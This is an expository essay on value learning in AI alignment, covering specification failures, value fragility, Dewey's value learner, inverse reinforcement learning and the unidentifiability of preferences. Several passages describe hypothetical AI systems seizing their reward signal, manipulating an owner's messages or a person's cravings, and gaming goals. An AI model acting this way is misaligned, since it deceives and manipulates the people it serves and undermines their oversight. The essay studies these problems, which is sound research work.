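# Why human values are hard to specify for AI systems, and whether value learning needs an empirical account of them

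## What a value learner is, and why values are not written in by hand

A value learner is a proposed kind of AI system that works out from evidence what people value and then acts on what it has learned. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The idea rests on the claim that nobody can write human values into a program by hand well enough to trust a very capable system with the result.

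Soares (2015) illustrates the claim in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a request to cure cancer. The operators of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, ask it to find a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. Even this fairly careful goal does not rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories across the biosphere or kidnapping test subjects. A clever enough system could predict that its operators would object, but the prediction alone would give it no reason to stop. Soares compares this to people using contraceptives even though they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Designers therefore have to give the system knowledge of what people want and also make it act on that knowledge. Soares defines the value learning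 problem as how to construct a machine that will "reliably learn what to value and to act as its operators intended".

### Why a short list of goals fails

People care about many things, and those things do not seem to reduce to one. A system that optimises for only some of them will often do worse than ignore the rest. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so achieves slightly more of the objective.

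In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple recogniser to detect happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then building a powerful system to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares replies that the most efficient way to do this is to manufacture enormous numbers of tiny animatronic figures that the recogniser classifies as happy. In ordinary life, nearly everything that looks like a happy human is about two metres tall and has moral worth, so nobody thinks to mention size or moral worth. Hibbard's goal depends only on the number of happy-looking things, and that number is highest when they are tiny and have no moral worth. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

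Designers can patch the goal, but each patch closes one route to maximising the same count, and they are unlikely to think of every route in advance. If they require real humans, the system drugs those humans. If they forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of the humans' brains directly. Soares cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell set a search algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit, and the algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. Taylor et al. (2016) report a similar pattern for a request to cure Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic, where naive attempts to formalise the request usually reward behaviour that nobody intended.

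Replacing patches with principles from moral philosophy also seems to fail. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce any consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe, literally and for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each replaying one blissful moment. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people so that they desire only to lie on the ground. Moral rules also fail, because they conflict or leave cases uncovered. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, observe that people frame their goals in concepts such as "money" or "flourishing humans", and a program needs some way to identify those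 things in its own model of the world.

Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they cannot show this for every moral theory, and they list many that they do not test. Their argument is therefore inductive, based on the short specifications that people have examined, which fail for much the same reason.

### Whether value is fragile

People often pair this claim with a stronger one. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. In his examples, losing one value is enough to make the others worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values except boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they reflect anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend who doesn't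 exist. He also imagines an agent that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience and so can't enjoy them, though he is unsure that such an agent is possible.

These are examples, and Yudkowsky leaves the long defence to his other writing. Soares likewise assumes the thesis without arguing for it. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, states it more generally: slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. In an essay from his series on otherness and control, Carlsmith finds one serious candidate for a formal argument. Two utility functions may agree across all the familiar outcomes. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down, so that the best outcome by one function is no better than a random outcome by the other. He does not think this argument is airtight,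 and it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

He also passes on Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are special cases, since each deletes a value outright. The post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?* notes the same gap between the examples and the general claim, and calls for a formal treatment.

A toy calculation shows how much hangs on this. Suppose a system has ten units of effort to divide between two goods, x and y, and people value the product x·y, so that a world lacking either good is worthless. The best split is five and five, worth 25. A system that maximises x alone puts in all ten units there and produces a world worth 0. Now take a system that knows about both goods and gets the balance slightly wrong, maximising x^0.6 · y^0.4. It chooses six and four, worth 24. The omission destroys everything, while the error of weighting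 costs 4 per cent. (The example is kind to the sceptic. With only two goods, the system has no chance to discover some strange object that counts as x by its definition and that people would find worthless.)

Carlsmith's most damaging doubt concerns differences between people's values. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. If small differences in values ruin everything, then under extreme optimisation those friends are no better than the paperclip maximiser, the field's stock example of an AI with a worthless goal, and most humans may be just as bad by one another's values. One could reply that human values would converge on reflection, but Carlsmith calls this an undefended empirical hypothesis. He thinks a great many humans would produce a far better outcome than a paperclip maximiser would. If he is right, some differences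 in values would not ruin everything, and the general form of the thesis is too strong.

The case against hand-written values still holds, because it needs only the claim about omissions, and a person writing a list of values is likely to leave something out. The general thesis, if true, would also count against value learners, since whatever a system learns from data will be slightly wrong. How accurate a learner has to be is therefore an open question. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* returns to it in a critique of a central argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

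### Why people cannot simply report their values

Muehlhauser and Helm assembled psychological evidence suggesting that interviewing people would not produce an adequate list of human values, however long, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Very few men noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made. Some said things like "I like her smile" when they had picked a solemn face. In another study, a patient whose brain hemispheres had been disconnected got up and walked when the word "walk" reached only his right hemisphere. Asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

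People seemed to have no better insight into their moral judgments. Muehlhauser and Helm cite findings that these judgments shift with the smell of fresh bread, a foul spray too faint to notice and a feeling of cleanliness. They also report that rule-based moral thinking, which many people consider rational, appears to be largely emotional.

They take a more mixed picture from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. Neuroscientists had found neurons in the primate brain whose firing rates encode the expected subjective value of the available actions, so the brain does represent something like utility. But several processes contribute to it. A "model-free" process repeats actions that were rewarded before, while a "model-based" one represents desired outcomes and plans towards them. The brain also appears to measure value against a shifting reference point, such as what the person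 is looking at or already owns.

This is the evidence as it stood in 2012. The smell experiments could all turn out to be wrong and the argument would lose little. The photographs matter more because they undermine asking people, the method the long list depends on. The neuroscience is harder to interpret because the complicated machinery it reveals can still serve simple ends. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that the model-based process may contain a fairly consistent "hidden" utility function, which other processes keep from showing in behaviour.

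### Learning the goal instead

Nobody can write down a formal criterion for recognising a cat in a video, but programmers build systems that do it by training them on examples. Soares suggests that values might be learned in the same indirect way. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compares this approach to the way children acquire values.

Examples can also leave things out. Muehlhauser and Helm, and later Soares, retell a parable about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did very well until someone gave it new photographs, which revealed that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. A learner trained on happy people and suffering people could make the same mistake and come to value anything human-shaped that says it is happy, including the animatronics mentioned earlier.

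Explaining what such a learner would compute requires some vocabulary. The example here is a delivery drone, taken from *Value learners and wireheading*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, such as 10 for a parcel on the right doorstep and 0 for a parcel in the river. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can calculate an action's *expected utility* by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, starts from a *reward function*, which scores each state or action as it occurs. The drone might get −1 for every minute in the air and +10 on delivery. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every situation, and the *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a state under some policy. If the drone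 is three minutes from the door and certain to deliver, its state has a value of 10 − 3 = 7, even though the reward at that moment is −1. This technical "value" is a forecast of reward, which differs from what the drone's owner values, so any claim that connects the two needs an argument.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, thinks reward is the wrong foundation. A reinforcement learner has the goal of maximising its expected reward, and no human goal is quite that. Soares describes where this could end: a user who controls the reward signal gets good behaviour only until the system is able to seize control of the signal. Dewey's value learner has a utility function as its target instead, one that nobody has to know at the outset. The designers supply a pool of candidate functions and an account of what counts as evidence for each. The system then picks the action a that maximises

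Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a complete history of everything the system observes and does, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if it takes action a. U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given the evidence in that history. The system chooses the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidates and weighted by their probabilities.

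Suppose the drone starts out thinking its owner is equally likely to want the parcel at home or at the office. If she wants it at home, delivery to the office is useless to her, but if she wants it at the office, finding it at home in the evening is a tolerable second best. The utilities are invented for this example.

| Action | Utility if she wants it at home | Utility if she wants it at the office | Expected utility at the start | Expected utility after the message |
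|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly home | 10 | 4 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Fly to the office | 0 | 8 | 4.0 | 6.9 |

Initially, flying home scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and flying to the office scores 4, so the drone heads for home. Then it reads a message in which the owner asks how late the office mailroom stays open. The designers have programmed the drone to assign such a message a probability of 0.6 if she wants the parcel at the office and 0.1 if she wants it at home. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the probability of the message under that candidate, giving 0.30 and 0.05, and divides each result by their sum. The office candidate now has a probability of 6/7 and the home candidate 1/7. The score for flying home drops to about 4.9, the score for flying to the office rises to about 6.9, and the drone turns round. It would have continued home if the probability of the home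 candidate had stayed above 2/7.

The formula weights candidates by the evidence at the end of each possible history, so it also gives the drone a reason to look before it acts. If the drone could check for the message first without losing any utility, its expected utility would be 0.30 × 8 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.20 × 4 = 7.7, against 7 for flying home at once. But the best home delivery is worth 10 and the best office delivery only 8, so a drone with a carelessly defined account of evidence might gain by influencing what the owner writes. Armstrong calls a problem of this kind "motivated value selection", in which an agent has an incentive to interfere with the process that selects its values. He sets out conditions under which some agents face it and a design that avoids it.

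### What would make a candidate correct

The more serious weakness is in the figures 0.6 and 0.1. If the designers swap them, assuming that the owner asked about the mailroom for a colleague and wants her own parcel at home, the same message sends the drone to her home, with an expected utility of about 9.1 against 1.1. The drone follows Dewey's rule correctly in both cases. More messages alone would not settle the matter, because the designers would need another pair of figures to interpret each one.

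*Desiderata for a model of human values* (Sotala, 2015) identifies this gap. It calls Dewey's rule a reasonable starting point, but one that offers "no criteria by which we or the AI could judge the correctness" of a candidate utility function. The office function might be the right one because of what the owner would choose, how she would feel when the parcel arrived, or what she would endorse after thinking it over, and these can differ. The paper lists properties that a good definition of human values should have. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) concludes that no existing proposal had offered a satisfactory definition.

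The pool of functions and the formula are the easy part. A value learner also needs data about people, such as the owner's messages or the observed choices from which inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function. It needs a human model, meaning assumptions about how a person's values produce those messages and choices, including mistakes; the 0.6 and the 0.1 are a very small human model. It needs a definition of its target, although some now hope that language models trained on human writing will make one unnecessary. Finally, it needs a way to extend what it has learned to situations its data never covered. Soares imagines a learner that tries to do this by asking questions. It asks about wind patterns in the first week and differences in elevation in the second, and the programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the happy human-shaped things need brains.

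## Inferring values from behaviour, and why behaviour alone cannot settle them

Behaviour is the obvious source of data for a value learner, because much of what people do bears on what they want. It is far more plentiful than answers to questions, and nobody has to think of the right question first. The standard way to use it is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) instead starts with optimal behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it.

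The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the method, uses driving as an example. A system could take recordings of human drivers and work out what weights would explain their driving, so a programmer would not have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Unlike a record of the drivers' steering, these weights would also apply to roads that none of them had used.

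### From a policy to a reward function

Suppose an office worker called Pete has only two places to be, his desk and the doughnut box in the kitchen. At every step he chooses where to go next, and he always chooses the box. The learner is given the possible states, the available actions, where those actions lead, and Pete's policy. It has to infer the reward of each state, assuming that Pete's policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn him more reward over time.

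Ng and Russell proved a condition that picks out the reward functions that fit such a policy. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and V for the value function under Pete's policy, so that

V = R + γ · P · V

Here P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another when Pete follows his policy. The number γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step he has to wait for it. Let Pₐ hold the same probabilities for some single action a. The policy is optimal for R exactly when, in every state and for every action a,

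P · V ≥ Pₐ · V

In other words, no single departure from the policy leads anywhere better.

If γ = 0.9 and the reward is 1 at the box and 0 at the desk, staying at the box for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The desk is worth 9, because from there Pete reaches the box one step later. Going to the box is better than going to the desk, so this reward function fits Pete's behaviour. If the rewards are swapped, the box is worth 0 and the desk 1, so going to the box is a mistake and the learner rejects that reward function.

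If both rewards are 0, every entry in V is 0, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds whatever Pete does. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is optimal for them. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits every policy in every environment, and observing behaviour can't rule it out.

Many other reward functions usually fit the behaviour too. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested preferring one that maximises how much better the observed action is than the next best one. They also added a penalty on the size of the rewards, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. These conventions are sensible, but the discarded reward functions fit the evidence just as well.

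### Ambiguity that more observation removes

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, ignoring differences that do not matter. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how far an optimal agent's reward function is identifiable.

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. If a reward function R fits a policy, so does αR + c for any positive α and any constant c. Adding c gives the agent the same extra reward in every state, and multiplying by α is like counting in cents instead of dollars. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore describe the same agent as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh remove this ambiguity by convention, setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. No experiment can rule out the all-zero reward function either, so they require a learner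 to succeed only on agents that care about something. They call these ambiguities "representational" unidentifiability.

Two reward functions can also differ in substance and still produce the same behaviour in the one environment the learner has seen. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth.

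An experimenter who could rearrange the world without limit could recover an agent's whole reward function, except for its units. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best state, the remaining state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for all the remaining states at once, so ten experiments locate each reward to within about a thousandth.

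Nobody has that much control over a person's life. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze where the largest reward was 10. With a single maze, even the best estimate from the older heuristics was off by more than 5 for the reward of at least one square.

A system that only has to perform as well as a person can sometimes do so without knowing what the person wants. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, such as speed or distance from other cars. Their algorithm may never find the right weights, but it produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. This works because a policy that collects the same amount of every feature as the expert earns the same reward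 whatever the weights are.

### The easy goal inference problem

Pete also tells his colleagues that he wishes he could stop. Basic inverse reinforcement learning can't treat this as evidence of what he wants, because it assumes that he acts optimally. It therefore infers that he eats doughnuts because he wants them more than anything else on offer. If the box were moved up three floors and he climbed the stairs to get one, the learner would infer that he wanted doughnuts even more than it had estimated. To reach any other conclusion, it has to allow that Pete makes mistakes and identify which of his actions are mistakes.

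Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolates the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour in his "easy goal inference problem". He gives the learner unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, including what the person would say if questioned. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even for a simulated human making simple decisions in a toy world.

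Even the most accurate model of Pete only predicts what he will do, such as going to the doughnut box at eleven o'clock despite his diet. An AI that follows the obvious strategy of acting on this model will therefore do what Pete would have done. Christiano writes that perfect accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". But people want help from AI systems partly because they hope for better decisions than their own. To do better than Pete, the system has to distinguish the parts of his behaviour to keep from the parts to drop, which requires a model of his mistakes.

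Predictive accuracy cannot select the model of mistakes either. Pete could be modelled as loving doughnuts and pursuing them sensibly, or as valuing his health but giving in to whatever is in front of him. If both models are specified carefully enough, they predict the same behaviour, including his complaints about his waistline, so a training process that rewards correct predictions does not favour either one.

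Christiano accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. Driving somewhere is such a case, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. He also doubts that describing human imperfection would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full. He thinks cognitive science might supply an answer, but is much more likely to show that the question was not well defined, because human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes. That result would undermine the hope that psychology will provide a definition of values. His argument makes the worry reasonable but doesn't show that no good definition exists.

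### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Christiano describes an unsolved problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it has no solution unless the learner starts with assumptions that behaviour cannot supply.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is their planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. All of the person's good sense, biases and blunders go into p. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner, given R, produces exactly that behaviour. The learner already knows π and the environment perfectly, as in Christiano's lookup table, so it has nothing left to observe and only has to split π into p and R.

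Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Pete's behaviour is therefore compatible with his loving doughnuts, loathing them, or caring only about stamps. Amin and Singh could remove the ambiguity in their mazes by moving the walls, but here the ambiguity remains even though the policy already covers every arrangement of the walls.

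Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of the is-ought problem, David Hume's point that no description of how things are entails a conclusion about how they ought to be. Pete's policy is a fact about what he does, but calling part of it a mistake appeals to a standard he fell short of.

The practical consequence can be measured as regret, the difference between the total reward that the best possible policy would earn under a reward function and the total that a given policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI with no information about which reward function is right cannot choose a policy that does tolerably under all of them. Their argument uses a theorem that Everitt and colleagues had proved for systems with a corrupted reward signal. For any policy the AI chooses, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could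 have under any reward function.

A short derivation shows where the half comes from. Take a policy and add its regret under R to its regret under −R, the same function with every sign reversed. Whatever the policy earns under R, it loses under −R, so its own score cancels and the sum is

(best possible score under R) − (worst possible score under R)

At least one of the two regrets must be half of this gap or more, so choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

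Suppose the AI runs Pete's office kitchen and has to decide once whether to order doughnuts, with rewards between −1 and 1. Its regret is largest, at 2, if it earns −1 when it could have earned 1. If one choice is worth 1 and the other −1, an AI that tosses a coin expects a reward of 0, whichever choice is better. Its expected regret is therefore 1, half the maximum, and no other rule guarantees less in the worst case. An AI that guesses may well be right, but the behaviour it has observed doesn't make a right guess more likely.

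### Pete under three pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a person. For Pete, the pairs are as follows.

| Planner | Reward function | What this makes of Pete | What an AI would do to raise the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns his actual policy for any reward function | 0 everywhere | He wants nothing and just happens to eat doughnuts | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
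| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does in each state, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, and every doughnut is a success | Keep him doing everything as he does it now |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does in each state, 0 for anything else | He wants to do anything else, and fails every time | Stop him eating doughnuts, and also stop him drinking water or calling a doctor |

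All three perfectly predict Pete's behaviour, including his complaints. Under the greedy pair, saying "I wish I could stop" is another thing he wants to do for its own sake.

A friend of Pete's would offer a different pair, in which he enjoys doughnuts a little and cares about his health a good deal (the reward function R), but his planner, p, gives too much weight to whatever is within reach. Reversing both the planner and the reward function produces another pair that fits his behaviour. The reversed planner, −p, turns any reward function into the policy that p would produce from its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore produces the same policy as applying p to R, which is Pete's. In the reversed account, Pete longs to be ill and dislikes the taste of sugar, and his planner reliably leads him to act against his own preferences. An AI that maximised −R would set about ruining his health.

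### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often have more hypotheses than the data can exclude, and they prefer the simpler ones, a policy known as Occam's razor. The paper's main contribution is an argument that Occam's razor does not rule out a planner that ignores its input, even though such a planner looks contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Start from any pair compatible with Pete's policy, including the friend's. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. Once the policy is available, another short instruction wraps it in a planner that ignores its input and attaches a reward of zero. The indifferent pair can therefore be at most slightly longer than any other compatible pair, including the shortest.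 Writing K for complexity and c for the length of the extra instructions,

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 200. The degenerate pairs then take at most 1,000,200 bits. If the friend's account takes 1,050,000 bits, a learner that prefers short descriptions will choose one of the degenerate pairs instead.

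This works only if the friend's account is longer than the degenerate pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is. An acceptable pair has to include the size of every bias in every situation. They cite an experiment on anchoring in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. The pair has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. The degenerate pairs include none of this detail, because under them Pete either never errs or errs at every step.

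They also argue that the policy alone does not determine these details. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known pair of gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Any split of Pete's behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore reflects something about the person who makes it. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for such splits and have not found one.

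Other measures of simplicity do not obviously make Occam's razor work. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent pair still rates as simple, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a new degenerate pair could use the indifferent pair's construction in some states and the greedy pair's in the rest, which would divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion required.

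### How much of this is proved

The theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour is beyond dispute, and so is the bound on regret. The result about simplicity is weaker in two places.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language in which the programs are written. A contrived language could encode the friend's account of Pete as the single symbol 0 and make every rival account extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, one where the conversions between pairs add no more than c bits, for some c that seems intuitively small. Defining a reasonable language in general is an old open problem, but the conversions are very simple operations, and a language that needed many bits to express them would look rigged.

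The other, more important weakness is that the inequality shows the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest compatible pair but leaves open which pair is shortest. If the friend's account were the shortest way to generate Pete's behaviour, the degenerate pairs would each be a few bits longer and the razor would give the right answer, if narrowly. Ruling this out requires any acceptable pair to be well above the minimum length, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. Showing that an acceptable pair is complicated is not enough, since Pete's behaviour is complicated too.

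The machine learning conference NIPS (2018) published its reviews of the submitted version. One reviewer called the assumption about complexity strong and unjustified, but expected the central claim to hold. The reviewer also noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found their defence of the assumption convincing and raised the score. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people without any experiments on them.

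Armstrong later tried a shorter version of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, so recovering both requires information from another source. A commenter objected that behaviour also contains a lot of information, much of it irrelevant to what people want. The reply was that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

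This reply seems right, and another reason also supports the conjecture. The shortest program that reproduces Pete's behaviour would presumably describe the processes actually in his head. Brains were not built as a planner with a reward function attached, so dividing those processes into what he wants and how he goes wrong would be an extra step. This is a judgement of plausibility, as is most of the support that Armstrong and Mindermann offer.

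The reversed pair is harder to rule out because it does not depend on the conjecture. It differs from the friend's account only by two minus signs. The few bits these signs seem to add do not let the razor choose between the accounts, because which account needs them depends on convention. An engineer who prefers to minimise penalties rather than maximise rewards would write the reversed version first and add the minus signs to get the friend's account, and nothing in Pete's behaviour marks a number as a reward rather than a penalty.

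Physicists face a similar problem when they split the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws, since someone could always propose an empty start and a single "law" that lists every event in order. They can still find laws because they can test a split by setting up new conditions and checking what happens. A complete policy already contains the result of every such test on Pete, so further tests cannot determine how to split it. Armstrong makes a related distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. People often attribute beliefs and desires to something to predict it, but a value learner attributes preferences to people to satisfy them, so the attribution that predicts best may not be the one to act on.

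### Evolution, brains and other people's opinions

In practice, people know more about Pete than the theorems assume. His friends know that he is an evolved animal with a brain, and most would agree that eating the third doughnut was a mistake. Perhaps the result would not apply to a learner with the same knowledge.

Evolution might explain human biases, which some researchers treat as good uses of limited computing power in the environments where people's ancestors lived. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this explanation could in theory indicate which planners a learner should expect, but they think using it would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. Christiano similarly thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, the most likely candidate is something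 like reproductive success, which is not the answer a value learner needs.

Looking inside the brain provides new evidence, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win, having worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be in love with him, take his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning cards, and want to flatter him by losing. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

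Someone who could read Alice's mind as a program could distinguish two versions of it. In one, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Neurons lack the names that a programmer gives to variables, so an investigator has to decide what each piece of brain activity represents, and that decision takes the place of the missing assumption.

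The theorems apply to human observers, such as Pete's friends, as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that if people routinely agree about who wanted what and who slipped up, they must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They make some reward functions more likely than others, or define what counts as roughly rational. Two examples are "People usually mean it when they say they regret something" and "Choices people make calmly reveal more than choices they make in front of an open box." Both seem sensible, and a learner given them could make good use of Pete's complaints, but it could not have derived either from any record of his behaviour.

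So knowledge about evolution, brains or common opinion can help a value learner a great deal, but only if the learner also has a rule for what that knowledge implies about what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions about planners and rewards would let a learner infer the rest from data. This is still only a hope, although Armstrong has since proposed a way to build a person's values out of such assumptions.

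The assumptions must also cover behaviour that somebody else has caused. Pete's complete policy includes what he would do after watching a manipulative advertisement, or after an injection that made him crave doughnuts. An AI could read the craving as his new preference or decide that something had overridden his old one, and both readings fit what he does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a mistake here would be dangerous, because an AI that gives even a small probability to the first reading may expect more reward from making Pete easy to satisfy than from helping him as he is.

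Psychology may be able to supply many of these assumptions at once. In his post on the information argument, Armstrong suggests that an AI with a good enough grasp of human concepts might only need to be told to read a collection of psychological research and treat it as roughly true. A commenter asked whether Armstrong, who already has a good grasp of human concepts, would arrive at the right assumptions that way. He said no, but he expected the approach to get much closer than the alternatives and thought it might be refined until it was correct. The AI would learn from the research that people discount the future steeply and misjudge what they will enjoy, but someone would still have to decide that the psychologists are right to count these as errors.

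## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

Most researchers who infer rewards from behaviour use a much simpler account of human error than a psychologist would. They assume that people aim at what they value and miss at random. The standard version, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each action proportional to

exp(β · value of the action)

where the value includes all the reward the person can expect afterwards. The number β stands for reliability. Someone with β = 0 picks at random, and the higher β is, the closer they come to always picking the best action. For any positive β, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

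### How a habit becomes a preference

Suppose Pete chooses between a doughnut and an apple every morning, and the apple is worth 1 unit more to him, all things considered. If noise were his only fault and β were 1, he would take the doughnut on 27 per cent of mornings. A learner that watched him for long enough could recover his preference.

But the doughnut box is open, and seeing it sways him as much as 2.4 extra units of value would, so he now takes the doughnut on 80 per cent of mornings. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality inverts the formula and concludes that the doughnut is worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more than the apple. After ten mornings and eight doughnuts, it favours this conclusion over the true one by about 460 to 1. After twenty mornings and sixteen doughnuts, the odds are about 210,000 to 1.

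Adjusting β does not help, because no positive value puts the apple first. The doughnut comes out ahead by 2.77 with β = 0.5 and by 0.69 with β = 2. Random errors cancel out over many observations, but an error that is always in the same direction remains and can't be distinguished from a preference.

### Writing the mistakes into the model

The obvious remedy is to include the error in the model of the human. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who can hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open, and who can change their minds as a temptation gets closer. It represents these changes of mind with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + k·d, where k is larger for more impatient people. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so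 a person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the smaller one when day 30 comes.

In one example, Alice is walking towards a vegetarian café when she passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would probably have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. Her route makes more sense if she set out for the café and didn't foresee the temptation.

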